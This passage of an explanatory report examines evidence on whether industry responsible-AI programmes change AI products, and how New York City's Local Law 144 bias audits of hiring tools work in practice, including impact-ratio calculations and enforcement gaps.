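Ramakrishnan asked for experts whose neutrality others could trust, but a developer free to choose among unlicensed evaluators, however competent, might choose a lenient one. The government would also have to prove, before any harm has occurred, that a catastrophe was imminent, using evidence that mostly belongs to the developer. The harm from a hiring tool that shortlists too few women would fall far below that threshold.

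## Whether company programmes change how AI is built

The screening tool's developer may run tests and reviews that no law yet requires. To find out whether such checks change what gets built, researchers have mostly talked to people who build AI for a living. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of these people, dating from 2019 to August 2025.

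Of the studies in the review, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 ran workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. Nearly all the evidence is therefore what practitioners say about themselves and their employers. Most of the studies also concern predictive systems, such as the screening tool, rather than generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia.

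Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft runs one of the largest responsible AI programmes. All nine had already published studies that qualified for the review. This doesn't seem to have made the review flattering, since much of it lists what companies still do badly. Selection bias in the underlying studies is a bigger worry. Engineers who volunteer to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and companies that let researchers in probably have good work to show them.

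### From awareness to less harm

A programme could change what engineers know, what they do, what they build, or what happens to the people on the receiving end. For the screening tool, the four outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | At the screening tool's developer | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Engineers know that the tool could disadvantage women | Their answers to questions |
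| Activity | They test each version and write up the results | Test logs and files |
| A changed product | They remove the feature that rewarded uninterrupted employment | Versions built with and without the programme |
| Less harm | Fewer good candidates miss an interview because of their sex | Records of what happened to applicants |

Each of these can happen without the next. Engineers can know about a problem and never test for it, or test for it and release the tool anyway. They can also fix the tool for nursing assistants, only for a hospital to use it on porters. There is a lot of evidence on awareness and activity, a little on changed products, and almost none on harm. The review was unlikely to provide evidence on harm because it covers only studies of practitioners.

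### What practitioners report

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. More recent studies describe people who can explain why these issues matter, even if their own jobs have little to do with them. The best evidence of a real change comes from Vaast, who in 2023 re-interviewed 26 practitioners she had first interviewed in 2020. They described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Because she interviewed the same people both times, a change of sample cannot explain the difference.

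Company programmes may not be the reason for practitioners' awareness, however. Practitioners in Europe often traced theirs to EU law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in 2018. The release of ChatGPT between Vaast's two rounds of interviews may also have raised awareness. Engineers may also be aware of different problems from those that concern the public. In one survey that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners were more likely than other people to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public cared more about safety and privacy.

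The evidence for a change in activity looks stronger. In the early studies, developers found biases "by happenstance" or started informal checks after casual conversations at work. Some had instructions to respond to public scandals, and preferably avoid them, but none to look for bias. Since 2023, researchers have described in-house procedures for fairness testing, and some developers call the work habitual where their employers support it. Companies have created jobs for responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Teams increasingly keep databases of failures that users report, and a few practitioners have performance targets that include good documentation. Most participants in the early studies had never used toolkits for measuring unequal treatment, but many practitioners now use free ones such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360.

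These are still self-reports, but an engineer is less likely to be wrong about whether her team has a test procedure than about how much her company values fairness.

Two problems have persisted throughout the period. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than the rest of AI development, and more than 120 report that practitioners lack the expertise or training for it. Managers assign engineers to the main model first, and the people responsible for fairness have to fit their tests into someone else's schedule. Over 100 papers also report that the available guidance is too general to apply to a particular product. Start-ups have the most difficulty because many are struggling to survive and have no dedicated staff.

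These counts show that the complaints turn up almost everywhere researchers have looked, but not what share of teams has the problem, because each paper counts once whether two of its participants complained or all of them did. A survey of software developers, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), gives proportions for part of the problem. Of the 22 respondents who prioritised release deadlines, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who prioritised investors' expectations. Respondents who put quality first reported significantly less interference. With only 22 people, the 64% for deadlines is compatible with a true figure between about 43% and 80%.

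### Counting the documents

Outsiders can check one of these activities, documentation, because many developers publish it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where companies, academics and hobbyists share AI models. In October 2022 the site held nearly 75,000 models, and 32,111 of them had a model card, a short description like the one the hospital received with the screening tool. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

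The cards described how developers had built a model much more often than how well it worked. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. The most popular models' cards covered these topics more often, with 39 of the top 100 covering limitations and 47 covering evaluation. Even when developers reported an evaluation, they tended to give a single figure for the whole test set. That figure could have been excellent for the screening tool's first version, even though its ratio for women was 0.74.

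Only 2% of the model cards discussed environmental impact, and software had generated about 85% of those sections automatically during training. The figures may be accurate, but a complete card is therefore weak evidence that anybody thought about its contents.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports fuller documentation in a later sample of 100 cards from the same site. Over 90% covered evaluation metrics and roughly 60% listed uses the model was not meant for, but only about 20% dealt with interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. These figures are not comparable with those of Liang and colleagues, so they do not establish that documentation improved. The later study chose a small sample and graded how complete each card was, while Liang and colleagues used a program to search all 32,111 cards for keywords.

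Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes per card. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In a batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 11% to 48%), with no clear change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The team suspects that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch. They may be right, but one positive result out of two is weak evidence.

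Downloads are also an odd measure of success for a responsible AI programme, because they show that people took up a model, and a useful model card can lead people not to. A useful card for the screening tool would have led the hospital not to use it for porters.

### Tests that engineers misunderstand

A company that counts its fairness tests will include the ones that engineers got wrong, and the review suggests there are many of these. In interviews from 2021 to 2025, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand how the available metrics differed. Two common metrics are disparate impact, which compares the share of each group that gets selected, and equal opportunity, which compares the share of each group's *qualified* members that gets selected.

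Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and the screening tool shortlists 200 of each. The selection rates are equal, so the disparate impact ratio is 1.0. Suppose also that 250 of the women and 200 of the men would have done the job well, and that the tool shortlisted 125 of those women and 150 of those men. Capable women then had a 50% chance of being shortlisted and capable men had a 75% chance, a ratio of 0.67. An engineer who reports only the ratio of 1.0 has calculated it correctly but missed that the tool was more likely to reject capable women than capable men.

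A more careful engineer would ask which comparison matters for this job and under this law. She would also have to find out who would have done the job well, which is hard because the hospital never sees rejected applicants do the job. A study by Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners instead ran every metric in the toolkit without knowing what each one meant. They then picked some of the metrics to argue that the model was fair, which is possible for almost any model when enough metrics are run.

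In another study, by Deng and colleagues, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This would not have fixed the first version of the screening tool, which penalised women because it rewarded uninterrupted employment. It could even make things worse, because engineers need that data to calculate either ratio. Data scientists have also put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model, and invented plausible reasons for behaviour that should have worried them.

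### Two experiments on engineers

Principles are the easiest part of a programme to put in place. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether they affect decisions. It used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, which describes the code as a basis for ethical decision making. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told a random half that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed it to them. They told the rest only that it rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online.

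Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) were willing to build something similar, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not seen it.

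The experiment was too small to show that the code is useless. The 95% interval around that difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer willing developers with the code to 24 points more, so a modest benefit remains possible. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, which would have narrowed any gap. But it is easy to give an ethical answer on a questionnaire, and if the code can't improve those answers, it seems unlikely to improve what developers do under pressure to deliver software.

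McNamara and colleagues also found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have built the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Students weren't randomly assigned to follow the news, so those 19 may simply have been more conscientious. But the difference is at least a hint that one vivid case might teach engineers more than written principles.

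The second experiment is much closer to the screening tool because it measured the algorithms that engineers built. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine learning engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The engineers then ran their algorithms on 20,000 new people, who had all taken a standard maths test, so the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers also fed the algorithms pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

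The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received what the registration of *Biased Programmers?* calls a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. One of these three groups received nothing else, another also received a reminder that the data might be biased, and the third received the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for bias.

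Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit was indirect, because engineers with good data worked longer and responded more to rewards for performance. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. For example, three algorithms might predict scores of 40, 50 and 60 for a woman whose real score is 60. If a reminder changes the predictions to 48, 50 and 52, the average squared error falls, but the predictions are still 10 points too low on average.

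Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. This fits the complaints about expertise in the interview studies, and it is a concern for companies whose programmes consist largely of guidance documents. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. A more varied team might still help, because men's algorithms tended to make the same errors as other men's, and averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out some of those errors.

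About 80% of the engineers were on a university training course and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. None of them had to contend with a launch date or a sales team. The experiment therefore shows that some parts of a programme can change a product when there are few obstacles. It does not show how much of that effect would remain in a company, where there are many obstacles according to most of the interview studies.

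### Products that companies changed or dropped

A programme that affects products should sometimes require the company to give something up. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed young AI companies about this in *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, *Start ups and AI ethics*, 58% had an ethical AI policy, but 40% had never made a sacrifice to apply one, such as discarding data, dismissing an employee or refusing a sale. If the 40% refers to the companies with policies, three in five of them had made such a sacrifice. Companies with policies were also more likely to seek expert advice and more diverse training data.

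It is hard to tell what the policies themselves achieved, because founders who care about bias may both write a policy and look for better data, and would perhaps have found the data anyway. Differences in funding make the policies' effect even harder to judge. Impink (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, reported that companies that dropped data or turned down business also tended to receive more funding. Investors may reward such restraint, or well-funded companies may find it easier to turn down customers.

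Cancelled products would be even better evidence than dropped data. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. In 77 of them (85%), the organisation had already deployed the system. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, played a part in 81 cases. Criticism from users, campaigners or journalists contributed in about half, and legal concerns in about four in ten.

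The researchers then surveyed practitioners and got very different results. Twenty-eight people described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, mostly before deployment, and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns came up in only three of these 17 cases, while problems in development, such as poor data or a model that didn't work, came up in 14. Organisational trouble and lack of resources were also common. One participant had warned a client that a system for reading leases might make things up, but the client wanted AI and the project went ahead.

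Neither set of cases is a fair sample. A database of public controversies will mostly contain systems that upset somebody, and it is unlikely to record a product that a review committee quietly stopped. The survey could have found such products, but 28 volunteers are too few to show how often committees stop anything. Still, most participants said they had no formal process for deciding whether to build a system at all. The toolkits they might have used offer little help with that decision, since most assume that someone has already decided to go ahead.

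Reasons for cancelling a product are also hard to establish from outside. Stanford University withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Alpaca after critics complained that the model spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping the demonstration running. Chappidi and Singh suggest that advocates of responsible AI use such concerns about cost by getting teams to work out early what it would cost to collect enough data or maintain a system properly. A manager who doesn't care whether scoring porters is fair to them might still drop the idea once she sees what it would cost to do well.

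The study also leaves out most design changes. HireVue, which sells hiring software, removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm, but the researchers excluded the case because the company kept the rest of the system. The case is one of the more interesting in the database on whether pressure changes products, though it doesn't show that an internal programme was responsible.

### Ethics washing and the expectation of law

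Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means appearing to do ethical work to win trust while carrying on as before. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners too feared that their procedures were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, usually because they were not given time to do more. Other studies describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Advocates inside companies often have to argue that responsible AI is good for profits, and many say this argument tends to produce surface-level compliance.

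This is good evidence that ethics washing happens, but weaker evidence that company programmes in general are a sham, because a team with too little time may run shallow tests without anyone intending to deceive the public. Applicants are affected the same way whether a developer's engineers misread a fairness metric or its managers never wanted to know the result, but the first case requires training and the second requires oversight by a regulator.

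The review also found that companies write policies, create jobs and pay for reviews when they expect regulation, even before anyone enforces it, and the critics have to explain this. Practitioners use the prospect of new law to persuade managers who would not listen to an ethical argument, and this works best where a legal department already has some influence. The start-up survey also found, according to Brookings, that companies with earlier experience of the GDPR were more likely to take costly steps such as dropping training data. Customers can have a similar effect. In two of the studies, work on explainability got support once buyers started asking for it.

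Budgets and staff are some evidence that a company wants more than publicity, which would cost less. But the money can also pay for procedures that don't change the product. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American discrimination law. When the law was vague, employers set up personnel departments and complaint procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good faith even where the treatment of workers had not changed. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later found much the same in privacy.

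A law can make it easier or harder for a developer to defend itself with a poorly chosen test. If a court considers only whether the developer tested a screening tool, any test is enough. Under California's employment rules, the quality of the test also counts, so a badly chosen metric is less useful as a defence. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, rather than fill in a standard template.

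In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for hiring tools by 16 months, unintentionally creating a test of how much the expectation of law matters. If companies were funding fairness work because they expected those duties, some should since have cut its budget or stopped hiring for it, and companies that sell only outside the EU should have changed less. If budgets have held up, customers or conviction may matter more than the interview studies suggest. The review can't settle this because it stopped collecting papers in August 2025, before the postponement.

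The evidence so far suggests that expected regulation makes companies do more, and that some of what they do is ethics washing. The most useful figure a company could publish would be the number of releases its reviewers refused, delayed or altered, with reasons. A count of reviews held, such as Microsoft's figure of nearly 2,500 in a year, does not show how much the reviews changed, if anything.

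### A trial that would settle it

Few researchers have examined whether responsible AI tools work. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications about 27 such tools, including software, checklists and workshop guides. Most evaluations assessed usability, meaning how easily people could use the tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, which the study defines as a causal link between using a tool and achieving its intended result. Usability and effectiveness can conflict, since engineers may like a checklist because it never makes them reconsider their work.

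Berman and colleagues recommend learning from medicine and education, where researchers routinely test changes to how people work. The US Department of Education, for example, runs a clearinghouse that grades the evidence for new teaching methods. Something similar could be done for a company's release reviews, and it would mainly require a fair comparison.

A company could study the effect of a new check by staggering its introduction, since it could hardly leave half its products unchecked just for research. Suppose a large developer decides to have an independent team test every product for unequal treatment, but has enough testers for only half its product teams this year. It draws lots to decide which teams start now and which start next year. At the end of the first year, outside researchers who don't know which products were checked measure all of them in the same way, using fresh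 data.

The researchers would need to follow every product from the day of the random draw, including those that never reached the market. Otherwise a check that worked by stopping the worst products would seem to have no effect, because those products would be missing from the results. The researchers should also record delays and design changes, and choose the fairness measure in advance so that nobody can pick one afterwards that makes the results look better.

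The number of products required depends on how common the fault is. Suppose 30% of products would have a serious fairness fault without the check and 15% would have one with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 95% standard, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 0.30 and 0.15, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or about 118 products in each group. The company would need more if each team builds several products, because products from the same team tend to share faults. A company that reviews nearly 2,500 products and features a year could still find enough.

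That would show whether the check changes products. To show that it reduces harm, the researchers would have to follow the products to customers such as the hospital and compare what happens to applicants. Unequal shortlisting is common enough for this to be feasible, provided customers share their records. Rare harms would require much larger studies. If a check halved the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%, the same formula gives about 4,700 products in each group, which is nearly four years of Microsoft's reviews. For catastrophes, the number of products needed would be too large for such a study to be practical.

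The greater obstacle is probably that companies have little reason to take part in a trial. It could reveal that an expensive programme does nothing. It would also leave a record of faults in products whose check was delayed, which lawyers for rejected job applicants could use against the company. Researchers would need a promise, before the random assignment, that they could publish whatever they found. If no company is willing, they can compare employers that must run a check with similar employers that don't have to. New York City's audit law for hiring tools makes this comparison possible.

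## Whether required bias audits change how hiring tools are used

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to commission a bias audit before using certain kinds of software to screen job applicants. So far, much of the research on the law has focused on trying to find these audits.

### Who must do what

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* in November 2021. It applies to software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend applicants, if the employer uses the result "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law requires the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not the company that built it, to get a bias audit.

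If the hospital group were in New York City, it would need an independent auditor to examine the screening tool within the year before using it and every year after that. It would have to post a summary on its website with the number of applicants in each sex and ethnic group, how each group fared, where the data came from and when the hospital group began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool on applicants living in the city, it would also have to tell them that software would assess them and what qualities it would look for. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the hospital group can usually refuse.

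The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

The law sets no passing score for a bias audit. It also doesn't require employers to take any specific action based on the results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's employer guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The department enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify. An employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool unless someone brings a case under general anti-discrimination laws, which a different city agency enforces.

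### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women:

Men: 80 / 200 = 40%

Women: 45 / 150 = 30%

Impact ratio for women: 30% / 40% = 0.75

The auditor repeats this for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity, such as Black women.

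A ratio of 0.75 is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Federal agencies have generally treated ratios below this threshold as evidence of adverse impact, and pymetrics used it to test its models. The federal employment commission has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and support for it may be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

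A low ratio can also be due to chance. With 350 applicants, the 95% interval around a ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.56 to 1.01, so chance could just about explain the whole gap. Ratios for small groups are even less reliable. In the example audit that the city included in its rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

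Ratios for very small groups can be mostly noise, so auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. People in those groups then get no information from the audit. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios in published audits because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

### What a good ratio can hide

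The hospital's audit would not show who got an interview. Because the screening tool gives scores, the rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, but the hospital interviews only the top fifth. Suppose 2,000 women and 2,000 men apply, and 1,000 of each score above the median. The published ratio would be 1.0. But if the top 800 applicants are 300 women and 500 men, 15% of women and 25% of men get interviews, a ratio of 0.60.

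Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, warned of this problem before enforcement began. They argued that neither the measure in the rules nor the comparison of groups' average scores in an earlier draft could reliably detect bias, because both ignore differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They found that both measures could fail on data from a real recruitment process as well as in invented examples.

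The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good candidates. Software that scored everyone at random would come close to 1.0 in a large enough sample. An employer with too few real applicants to analyse may use "test data", for which the city has set no standards. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In some, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which makes any tool look fair if every group's scores come from the same random draw. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

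The 116 audits came in 44 reports, some of which covered several tools or jobs. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest.

Several employers can pool their records of real applicants for an audit, even if they used the tool for different jobs. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on a pooled audit that includes none of its own applicants. The hospital could therefore have started scoring porters based on an audit of the tool's scores for nursing assistants at other hospitals. A porter who looked up the audit might not have been able to tell which job it covered, since Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they read.

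Missing information about applicants causes more trouble still. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, which made it possible for Gerchick and colleagues to calculate how much difference those people could make. If *n* women apply, the tool selects *s* of them, and *x* further applicants do not give their sex, then the women's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

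*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ women's rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose 30 people of unknown sex applied along with the 200 men and 150 women. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/180, or 25%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 75/180, or about 42%. With the men's rate held at 40%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could range from 0.63 to 1.04.

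Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios for which they could do this calculation might be below 0.8. That is a worst case, because it assigns every applicant whose group is unknown to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors could easily reduce this uncertainty by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 12 of the 30, the range would narrow to between 0.67 and 0.88. The law does not require auditors to report this number. The city also forbids them to infer people's sex or ethnicity from other information, which prevents wrong guesses but means the missing data stays unknown.

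Even a complete and accurate ratio would cover only sex and ethnicity, so it would not show applicants how the tool treats older people or people with disabilities.

### Why so few audits are public

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University in the autumn of 2023 to look for audits as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had published an audit.

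The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of porters. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But other searches also found few audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could identify only about 20 employers with a published audit. After more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had audits for roughly 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

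None of this shows how many employers are breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The hospital shortlists by score, so it would need an audit. A second hospital could buy the same tool but have recruiters give equal weight to the score, the CV and a reference. It would not need an audit, and its applicants could not tell from outside that it used the score differently.

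Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and an outsider cannot tell whether it has broken the law or has no duty under it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. A ratio of 0.6 on the hospital's website could help any woman it had rejected sue for discrimination, and a suit like the one applicants have brought against the software company Workday can cost far more than the city's fines. Ramakrishnan's worry about liability is similar, but here the employer already knows the result and would prefer to keep it private.

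Some evidence suggests that employers act on this incentive. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective system of auditing. Several audit firms told them of clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some interviewees also believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market have a ratio below 0.8 for some group, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low.

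Gerchick and colleagues' later and larger collection looks less favourable, since 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. But that figure counts audits, and each audit contains many ratios, so the two results are closer than they seem. The city's example has 23 ratios, three of which are 1.0 by definition, leaving 20 that could be low. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the earlier collection, and they were scattered at random, an audit with 20 ratios would have about a 38% chance of including one. All the low ratios in the later collection involved ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex, so none came from comparing all women with all men.

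Employers publish some unflattering audit results, but it is unknown how many they withhold. The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### Auditors and their clients

Under the rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the developer during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest, since otherwise no paid auditor would be independent. The city does not approve or license auditors, so an employer that dislikes one auditor's approach can look for another.

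The bigger difficulty is getting access to the applicants' records and the software, which the employer or the developer holds. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that to make realistic test data, auditors must at least be able to run the tool on inputs they choose, which the law does not guarantee. The city also expects a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't define the term, so each auditor has to decide how much data is enough. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company makes software for these audits, also list data requirements and reliability among the problems they met.

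In the pymetrics audit, the auditors had the right to publish negative findings themselves after 30 days. Local Law 144 gives auditors no such right. The employer publishes the summary, so a ratio of 0.6 may never be made public. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. This could be because the auditor was lenient or because clients didn't publish the audits their tools failed.

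Auditors that depended less on their clients would probably be tougher on them. The city could assign auditors to employers, or have auditors file their results directly with the department. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep all audits in one public place. Registration would also stop employers from overwriting the previous year's audit with the new one, as some have done.

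### Complaints that never arrived

The department has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It asks complainants for details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used, let alone its name, so an employer's failure to give notice also makes a complaint less likely.

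Those who did know could still have trouble filing a complaint. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's complaint line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

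The department had also examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The Comptroller found only possible violations, and one company could account for several, so the figures do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 were also an unusual group, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified them as companies that published audits. They were therefore making some effort to comply, and the comparison gives no information about companies that posted no audit.

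The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence carries little weight, because an agency that waits for complaints and does not receive most of them will see few violations however many there are. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations.

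Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and would gain from stricter enforcement. Their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings. They report that the Comptroller thought the department could look for violations without waiting for complaints, but Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such investigative powers. If the Comptroller is right, the department chose to wait for complaints and could start looking for violations itself.

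New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection may now enforce Local Law 144 more actively. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they wrote in 2025. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, after the Comptroller's report. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, all of which produce more complaints than software that applicants cannot see.

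### Which part failed

In New York, some of the faults lie in enforcement and others in the audit or the law itself. The evidence therefore does not show that required audits fail, or that they would work if the city enforced the law.

| Fault | Would stricter enforcement fix it? | Would a better audit fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer with a duty to publish posts nothing | Yes | No |
| An employer gives the score just too little weight to need an audit | No, the law needs a wider scope | No |
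| An auditor uses random scores as test data | Only if the city sets a standard for test data | Yes |
| The audit compares groups at the median, not at the employer's cut-off | No | Yes |
| Many applicants' sex or ethnicity is unknown | No | Partly |
| An employer keeps using a tool with a ratio of 0.6 | Only through discrimination law | No |

If the city had fined every employer that failed to publish an audit, applicants would have had many more audits to read, but the screening tool could still have had a ratio of 1.0 at the median and 0.60 on the shortlist. A much better audit would also have made little difference, because so few employers published one.

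The last row matters most for accountability. By Bovens's definition, publishing a summary is not enough to hold the hospital to account; someone must also be able to question the hospital and impose a consequence. The city can penalise the hospital for not having an audit, but not for poor results. It hoped that applicants would avoid employers with poor results, which would lead employers to demand fairer tools. But applicants seldom find the audits, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the ones they read contained enough explanation to help anyone decide whether to apply. An applicant would also need to know how the hospital's human recruiters treat people like her, which no employer has to publish.

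Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer there cannot comply just by publishing a number. Combining such a ban with required bias audits seems better than either alone, because the ban is hard to enforce without figures on how each group fared.

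### Whether an audit has changed a tool

The clearest change Wright and colleagues found was at a company that had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. The company had avoided an audit rather than changed its hiring in response to one, and its applicants in the city may have been better or worse off with human recruiters.

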